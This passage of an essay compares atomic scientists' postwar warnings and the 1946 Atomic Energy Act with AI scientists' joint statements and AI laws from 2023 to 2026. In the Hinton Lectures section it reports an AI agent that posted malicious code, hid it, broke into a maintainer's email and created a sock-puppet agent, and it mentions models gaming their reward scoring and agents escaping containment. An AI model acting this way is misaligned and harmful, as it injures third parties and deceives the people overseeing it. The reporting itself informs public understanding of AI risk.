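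Other scientists wrote to frighten a much larger audience. Harold Urey, who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes, began an article in the magazine *Collier's* in January 1946 with the words "I write this to frighten you." *One World or None*, a book of essays by Einstein, Szilard, Oppenheimer and others, sold about 100,000 copies that year. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a similar bomb would do to Manhattan and estimated that it would kill 300,000 people.

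Einstein and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in May 1946 to pay for this work. They hoped to raise $1 million, and they passed donations on to the *Bulletin* and similar groups. The committee published six facts that it said all scientists accepted. Some were sound, including the points that other nations could rediscover the American processes and that no military defence was in sight. But it also claimed that preparing for atomic war would ruin the social order, and that any future war would "surely destroy our civilization". Those were political forecasts presented as scientific fact, at a time when the United States had about nine bombs.

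Americans did become less favorable toward the bomb. In September 1945, Gallup found that 69 percent thought its development was a good thing and 17 percent thought it was a bad thing. By October 1947, the figures were 55 and 38 percent. The campaign probably contributed, but relations with the Soviet Union had also soured in those two years, and John Hersey's report on the survivors of Hiroshima had reached millions of readers in 1946. Events could also calm people down. After the navy tested two bombs on a fleet of old ships at Bikini in July 1946, the journalist William Laurence wrote that the public's awe had largely given way to relief, because most of the ships stayed afloat.

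Fear of the bomb did not necessarily make people want what the scientists wanted. In the autumn of 1945, about seven in ten Americans thought the United States should keep the secret of the bomb rather than give it to the United Nations. Someone terrified of atomic weapons may reasonably want their own country to have the most. Rabinowitch concluded in 1951 that scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational but had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

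Later research helps to explain this. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on frightening messages, most of them about health, and found that the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. A reader of *Collier's* could not set up international control of atomic energy in the way that a smoker can stop smoking. By the end of 1948 the Emergency Committee had decided that educating the public was "a long-range task which cannot be solved on an emergency basis", and it closed in 1951.

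### Six joint statements on AI

Hinton's first warnings also lacked a remedy. In May 2023 he said that the answer to climate change was to stop burning carbon, but that with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". Over the next three years, AI scientists published a series of joint statements in which they tried to set out what should be done.

| Date | Who signed | What they asked for | Response |
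|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023, pause letter | More than 1,100 people at first, including Bengio, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, but not Hinton | All laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No leading laboratory paused |
| 30 May 2023, extinction statement | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | To make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war | In July, 70 percent of US voters in a poll agreed |
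| 20 May 2024, paper in *Science* | 25 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Yao and Daniel Kahneman | Well-funded expert regulators, compulsory risk assessments, proof of safety from developers, and rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capabilities | At a summit in Seoul the next day, 16 companies made voluntary promises |
| 22 October 2025, superintelligence statement | More than 1,000 people at first, including Hinton, Bengio, Susan Rice and Prince Harry | No development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it | The companies carried on |
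| 18 September 2026, oversight letter | More than 100 people, including Hinton and Stuart Russell | Independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company, on five minimum conditions | Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators |
| 28 September 2026, intelligence explosion paper | 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark | Reports on how far AI is automating AI research, a speed limit on capabilities, and the means to shut down risky experiments | A White House accord at about the same time promised outside auditors but no speed limit |

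In 2023 Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic", arguing that China would not stop if the United States did. Daniel quotes him as wanting to continue development but put "comparable resources into making sure it's safe". By October 2025 he was ready to sign a call for a ban, though only on superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the 2023 letter had no impact on the industry's pace. The article also quotes Russell as saying that the new statement was not a ban in the usual sense but a "proposal to require adequate safety measures". His description understates the proposal, since even a safe system would have needed the public's approval.

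The requests did not become steadily more precise. The pause letter already specified a model and a length of time, so anyone could see that the laboratories had ignored it. The extinction statement was the vaguest of the six. It was a single sentence with no request to anyone in particular, which made it easy for the chief executives to sign.

From then on the requests grew more practical. The *Science* paper contrasted the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. It also called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Russell stressed the need for strict government regulation, not "voluntary codes of conduct written by industry", but the Seoul summit produced voluntary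 promises.

thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories who signed a letter in July 2026, which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed. As The Decoder explains, the signers wanted the technical and political tools for companies and countries to slow down together if they ever needed to, because none wants to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Asking for the ability to slow down can win more support than asking for a slowdown, but it leaves open who would decide when to use that ability.

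### Evaluators inside the companies

The signers of the September oversight letter dealt with that kind of detail. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out their five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent. A frontier AI company may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
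3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings after a time-limited check for sensitive material, and to speak to the company's board directly.
4. Companies must not punish them for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. They should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

An outsider could check most of these within a year. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that David Duvenaud, who once led a team at Anthropic that tested models for alignment, signed because he thought companies should not be "grading their own homework". *Governance*, by Transluce, the testing group that chairs the forum, later reported more than 200 signers.

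Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions how independent these evaluators are. The forum is a coalition of twelve testing organisations, and many of them share board members, former industry staff and donors from the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on extinction risks. One signer, Page Hedley, runs the standards organisation Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy. The five conditions allow all of this, because they cover ownership and payment but not evaluators' past employers or shared funders. People who can test a frontier model have often worked at a company that builds one, so a ban on former employees would exclude many qualified evaluators. But Bak-Coleman's comparison with nuclear safety points to a better arrangement, since the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants work for the government.

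### The intelligence explosion paper

Ten days after the oversight letter, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) listed requests and explained how such an explosion could happen. AI systems already do some AI research. If they come to do all of it, better systems will build their successors faster, and those successors will work faster still.

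Whether this speeds up or fizzles out depends on *r*, the number of times that AI research ability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In a simplified version of the argument, the workforce is entirely AI, so its speed rises with its ability. Each doubling of ability then takes a fixed fraction of the time that the one before it took:

time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

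If *r* is one, the pace stays the same, and if it is above one, each doubling is quicker than the last. According to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese account of the paper, past data from three areas of AI research suggest values of about 1.2 to 1.9, so each doubling would take between 89 and 72 percent as long as the one before. The researchers calculated that if such returns held after full automation, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so that a year's worth would take about five weeks.

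The estimates of *r* come from a period when people did the research with growing amounts of computing power. A company can copy an AI researcher much faster than it can build a data centre, so a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the loop. Chan and colleagues called their evidence preliminary, so it makes sense that their first request is for companies to report how much of their research is automated and how fast their models are improving. Governments could then see the loop starting. The request for a speed limit is less developed, because the summary for policymakers gives no number.

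In October, Hinton also joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

### The Hinton Lectures

Hinton spoke in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, at the public lectures on AI safety named after him. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that he admitted he and his colleagues had been wrong to assume, throughout his career, that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thought that nobody knew how to control such systems, and compared the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult.

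The main speaker was Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Both men called the method a temporary fix. It rewards a model for high scores whether or not it aims to help, and models have begun to game the scoring.

Christiano gave an example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. An audience learns more from this example than from a probability, because they can see what the agent was trying to do and how it treated the person in its way.

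Christiano also said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and meaningful risks in the next six to twelve months. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent covers decades. Christiano's warning is more alarming, and people will be able to judge it much sooner.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They and other critics argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased algorithms, fake images and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the editorial, argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

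That defends the warnings but does not show whether they distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The study randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI. If the critics were right, people who read about extinction should have cared less about present harms.

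| What participants rated, after reading about existential risk | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 in the first experiment, +0.25 in the third |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 in the first, +0.12 in the third |
| How serious immediate harms would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 in the second, +0.11 in the third |
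| How likely immediate harms are (1 to 10) | +0.36 in the second, +0.07 in the third |

Only the drop of 0.42 supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about three or four of those would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of significance (*P* = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The rise in concern about existential harm was much more robust. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

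This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or fake images. But the participants read a few headlines once and could worry about as many things as they liked. Politicians have limited time for AI bills and editors have limited space on the front page, so they have to choose between issues. The experiments did not test how they do that.

The oversight letter suggests that experts can support the same oversight without agreeing on which danger is worst. Hinton signed it alongside Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing bias in facial recognition, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about superintelligence.

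### Do the warnings advertise the product?

An article in The Wire Science asked "why Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". Its first answer was that AI companies sacrifice less by talking about a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm they already do. Saying that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful.

The suspicion fits some signers. Musk signed the pause letter less than two weeks after incorporating his own AI company, xAI, which stood to gain from a six-month pause by the leading companies. The chief executives gave up nothing by signing the extinction statement. The suspicion doesn't fit Hinton and most of the academics well, since they have no model to sell. According to the same article, there was also no obvious path from existing models to an AI that could get around efforts to contain it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents did get around such efforts,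 which weakens that part of the argument.

Hoes and Gilardi found that frightening headlines raised people's estimates of what AI could do, as the critics would expect. But they asked about AI's capacity for harm, not whether people wanted to buy it or invest in it. An experiment could show some investors a prospectus with a company's safety warning and others the same prospectus without it. Until someone runs such an experiment, how far these warnings work as advertising is a matter of opinion.

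### Do repeated alarms wear out?

In some settings, people learn to ignore warnings after false alarms. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that more people died in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

Most warnings about AI have no deadline, unlike a tornado warning, which proves right or wrong within the hour. The passage of time therefore can't prove them wrong, which makes them harder to learn from. The *Bulletin* announced in 2020, 2023 and 2025 that its Doomsday Clock was closer to midnight than ever, and no event could have shown that any of those settings was wrong.

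Christiano's three years are a real deadline, and it is possible to work out what a quiet three years should do to the warning. Suppose someone is evenly split between two views, one that puts the chance of a takeover in that time at 50 percent and another that puts it at 1 percent. (These figures are invented, as Christiano gave no number.) If nothing happens, then

*P*(first view) = 0.5 × 0.50 / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.34

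The first view should lose some, but not all, of its support. The public is likely to be less forgiving if it hears "three years" as a prediction.

The public has shown little sign so far of tiring of warnings about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that worry was growing, after more than three years of public statements. That could be because the warnings in 2026 came with actual break-ins. A long stretch without incidents would be a better test of fatigue.

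### What the polls show

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found on 30 September that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A week later, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people would like to slow AI down rather than end it.

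Polls showing that the public fears AI do not show that scientists' warnings caused the fear. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presents a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believe AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity, but a poll records people's views and not the source of those views. In the months before these polls, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused its training, and many people were worried about their jobs. Any of these could have raised concern even if Hinton had never left Google.

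The poll details do not match Hinton's message very well either. Quinnipiac found that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity, whereas his main warning is about loss of control. YouGov found that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI very serious, so people's politics influence how they judge the danger. Concern was also already high in July 2023, when 70 percent of US voters endorsed the extinction statement, about the same share as Quinnipiac found three years later with a different question.

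To find the effect of a warning, researchers need a comparison:

effect = change among people who heard it − change among similar people who did not

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured how an audience's estimates of AI risk changed after a public warning. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026, and Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. Eighty-nine people in the audience estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after the event, and the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

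Kestin and Soares had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Some people may have felt they ought to look persuaded. Even if we take the results at face value, an hour with a committed advocate moved the average by about six points, and 61 percent of the audience did not change their answer.

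## Turning a warning into national law

Public fear becomes law only if someone drafts a bill, finds a sponsor and protects it through months of amendments. The atomic scientists got a law within a year of Hiroshima, although it imposed far more secrecy than they had asked for. AI scientists have been asking for binding rules since 2023. American legislators have so far mostly required companies to describe their precautions, while Europe has gone somewhat further.

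### The May-Johnson bill

When the war ended, the army was running the American atomic laboratories and plants under emergency powers, and nearly everyone agreed that Congress had to replace this arrangement. War Department lawyers had already drafted a bill for the Interim Committee. Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945. May declared the hearings over after one day, having called four witnesses who all supported the bill: Robert Patterson, Groves, Bush and Conant.

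The bill would have created a commission of nine part-time members and left daily decisions to a full-time administrator. Serving military officers could have held any of these posts. The commission would have controlled atomic research as well as weapons, and people who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison.

Szilard and many younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos thought this would make the army's wartime control permanent. They feared that a physicist could break the law by discussing ordinary research. They also thought other countries would hardly believe American offers of international control if generals ran the American programme.

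Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence sent a telegram on 11 October urging Congress to pass the bill quickly. Oppenheimer wanted it passed because staff were leaving the laboratories, where nobody could tell them what would happen next, and because he thought that settling the domestic question would clear the way for talks with the Soviet Union. He also trusted Bush and Conant, who had helped to shape the bill. Fermi's collaborator Herbert Anderson wrote to a colleague that the signers "were duped" and had never had a chance to see the text. Anderson had a point, since Oppenheimer told senators a few days later that he did not know much about the bill.

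### How the scientists beat it

Szilard took legal advice from Edward Levi, a law professor at Chicago, and then visited congressional offices with the physicist Edward Condon. May gave in to the protests and held one more day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and Anderson spoke against the bill, and Oppenheimer spoke for it.

On 1 November scientists from the main sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Some took leave from their laboratories to work in Washington, where they explained fission to any legislator who would listen. They also asked churches, unions and civic groups to write to Congress, and a wider publicity campaign that began at the same time helped them.

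Some of the scientists' allies cared more about the president's authority than about free research. James Newman, a lawyer in the White House office that managed the return to a peacetime economy, objected that the commission proposed in the May-Johnson bill would be largely beyond the president's control. Truman, who had backed the bill in October, turned against it, and it never came to a vote on the House floor.

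Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, meanwhile persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired. Condon became its scientific adviser. Newman helped write the bill that McMahon introduced on 20 December, which would put full-time civilians in charge.

In February 1946 Canada announced that it had detained suspected members of a Soviet spy ring. Senators grew much more worried about secrecy, and Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving a military board the power to review everything the commission did. After the scientists' supporters sent many letters, Vandenberg accepted a liaison committee that would deal only with military matters. The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79 in July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

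| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Nine part-time members and a full-time administrator | Five full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
| Military role | Officers could hold any post | No seat for the military | A liaison committee could appeal to the president through the service secretaries, and an officer headed the weapons division |
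| Information | Commission sets secrecy rules, with prison for offenders | Basic science free, technical information shared as widely as security allowed | All "restricted data" secret until the commission released it |

### What the 1946 Act changed

The scientists won a civilian commission, which took over from the army on 1 January 1947. Their campaign probably decided the outcome. Truman and the War Department both supported May-Johnson in early October, and May had tried to finish with the bill in a day. The delay gave Newman and McMahon time to produce an alternative.

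The scientists lost on secrecy. McMahon's committee renamed a section on the "dissemination" of information to "control" of information. Restricted data covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of their fuel, and the use of that fuel for power. A physicist who had an idea in one of these areas could therefore hold a state secret without ever having worked for the government. A court could impose the death penalty on someone who passed on such data to injure the United States, a harsher punishment than any in the bill the scientists had defeated.

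The Act also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who needed access to restricted data. When the commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance eight years later, it cited his associations and defects in his character.

The Act cut off the exchange of atomic information with Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that cooperation would continue after the war, but the agreement was secret and few legislators knew about it. McMahon reportedly told Churchill later that he would not have written the law that way if he had seen the agreement. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb.

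Civilian control did not slow weapons work either. The Act made bomb production one of the commission's duties, subject to the president's consent, and the American stockpile grew from 9 weapons in 1946 to 170 in 1949. Most of the scientists who opposed May-Johnson had hoped that international control would make such a stockpile unnecessary, which no domestic law could do.

### The 2023 executive order

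On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden, acting without Congress, issued the first American rules aimed at frontier AI in Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It gave officials no power to stop a release. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* summarises the other provisions, most of which dealt with matters such as privacy, discrimination and lost jobs.

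Six days before Biden's order, Hinton, Bengio and others released the first version of their *Science* paper, which asked governments to require registration of powerful models and reports of incidents. Biden's order was similar, but officials had been working on it for months, so the paper cannot have prompted it. The statements of spring 2023 and the arrival of ChatGPT may have contributed more. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had also become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

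Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress because Biden had imposed the rules by executive order. In a new order three days later, Trump called existing AI policies "barriers to American AI innovation".

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order, which invited companies to submit their most capable models for government review before release. This was at most a partial return to Biden's policy, because Biden had required companies to report and Trump only asked them to. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) nevertheless calls it a full circle.

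### California's two bills

Hinton and Bengio were much more directly connected to California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 extinction statement. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

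In August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum for effective regulation". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that national security was a matter for the federal government. LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection had helped start the boom in neural networks, also opposed the bill. LeCun thought governments should regulate uses of AI instead of research on it. Li argued that developers could not predict everything other people might do with an open model, and that the threat of liability would discourage companies from sharing models that universities needed.

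Wiener addressed some of these objections. He limited the shutdown rule to models the developer still controlled, dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the circumstances in which the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, though a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

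Newsom asked a group of experts co-led by Li to suggest a better approach. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on these ideas. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The bill dropped SB 1047's outside audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for judging models by size, yet SB 53 still applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This suggests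 that SB 1047's opponents cared more about its obligations than its threshold.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the ability of a model at the threshold *t* months later with

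operations needed = 10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/8)

After two years this comes to about 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth of the threshold. A company could then build an equally capable model without falling under the law. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### New York and the fight over state laws

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with support from Hinton and Bengio. That version forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended Act is stricter than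 SB 53 in one respect, giving developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Companies had warned that fifty different state laws would be hard to follow. The complaint is reasonable, although New York answered much of it by copying California's law. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

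In June 2026, OpenAI suggested another approach, "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the main state rules into national law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That could improve safety if the federal rules were stronger than the state ones, but could reduce it if Congress later weakened the federal rules and kept the override.

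### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the most demanding law on frontier models. The European Commission's 2021 first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added such rules during negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the rules with codes of conduct that companies would apply to themselves, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral.

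The rules survived in reduced form. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

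Bengio helped lead the independent experts who drafted the code of practice explaining how to meet these duties. This is the clearest case of one of the pioneers shaping how companies comply with a binding law. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies must obey the Act either way.

In July 2026 the EU postponed another part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved their start dates from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply before the EU had finished the technical standards. The delay hurts people who face biased software now, but it does not affect the duties on frontier models, the ones that bear on Hinton's main warning.

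Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October 2026 that the Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The 2026 break-ins give some reason to doubt this, because the Act exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and some of the agents that escaped were internal. Under the code of practice, developers should manage risks throughout a model's life, but it is less clear what the Commission could do about a model that a company never sells.

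### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord that Amodei and Musk signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, for Anthropic and xAI, is one page long. The other signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company agreed to:

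1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and ensure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator make the same check;
4. set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee the work.

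The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether Congress might "over time" turn the steps into law. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. In July 2023, several promised the Biden White House outside testing.

The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, celebrated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

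The case for this approach is that a voluntary agreement can start at once and that the companies know more than Congress does about monitoring their models. Trump's officials have since added deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they met the six companies. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and control standards and board reviews will follow in January. But a company that misses a deadline or ignores a bad audit faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. The accord resembles the evaluators' letter that Hinton had signed eleven days earlier only in outline, because the quoted commitments don't require auditors to publish their findings.

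The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would reportedly make reviews of AI models mandatory, by unanimous consent. One objection defeats such a request, and Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, as cited in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

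Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz's talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a safety bill of his own had also stalled. Cruz told the reporters he was frustrated by the lack of an agreement. Two weeks earlier, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had pressed their leaders for a vote on another bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

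### The bills before Congress in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
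| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main power | Block a model, or limit how fast capabilities grow | License each advanced model before release | Block a dangerous model |
| Main weakness | Most measures start after 18 months | No Republican sponsor | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the drug-style approval that Hinton asked for in October. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would require human oversight of automated AI research and let the government set the kind of speed limit that Hinton and his co-authors proposed in their September paper on that research. The draft appeared about two months after the paper, but the timing alone does not show that the paper led to it, since Amodei and others had also been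 asking for limits on speed.

The waiting period is a serious flaw in the SAFE AI Act. Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months, but the regular rules would start in mid-2028 at the earliest, even if Congress passed the bill at once. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately.

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

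The bill includes much of what Hinton asked for in the October 2025 statement, but the sponsors' summary leaves out that statement's conditions for lifting the ban. The bill's definition of superintelligence is also very broad, covering any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing models arguably qualify. The bill separately bans systems with "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to deceive people as one of these traits, and some current models have shown it in tests. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but a court would have to apply the bill's text.

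Some opponents told Casar that the United States should not pause without an international agreement, because other countries could carry on. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but the bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push legislators towards light rules that address the main worries without sacrificing innovation. Supporters of stronger bills might reply that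 rules light enough for Trump to sign would add little to the accord he already has.

### What weakened the laws

Scientists in 1946 faced no real equivalent of industry lobbying, since the government owned the bomb plants and their main opponent was the army. AI companies have money and expertise. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group whose first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. The donations don't prove that money bought the policy, since Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The clearest evidence of industry influence is in California and New York, where audits and bans on release were dropped but disclosure rules, which cost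 companies much less, survived.

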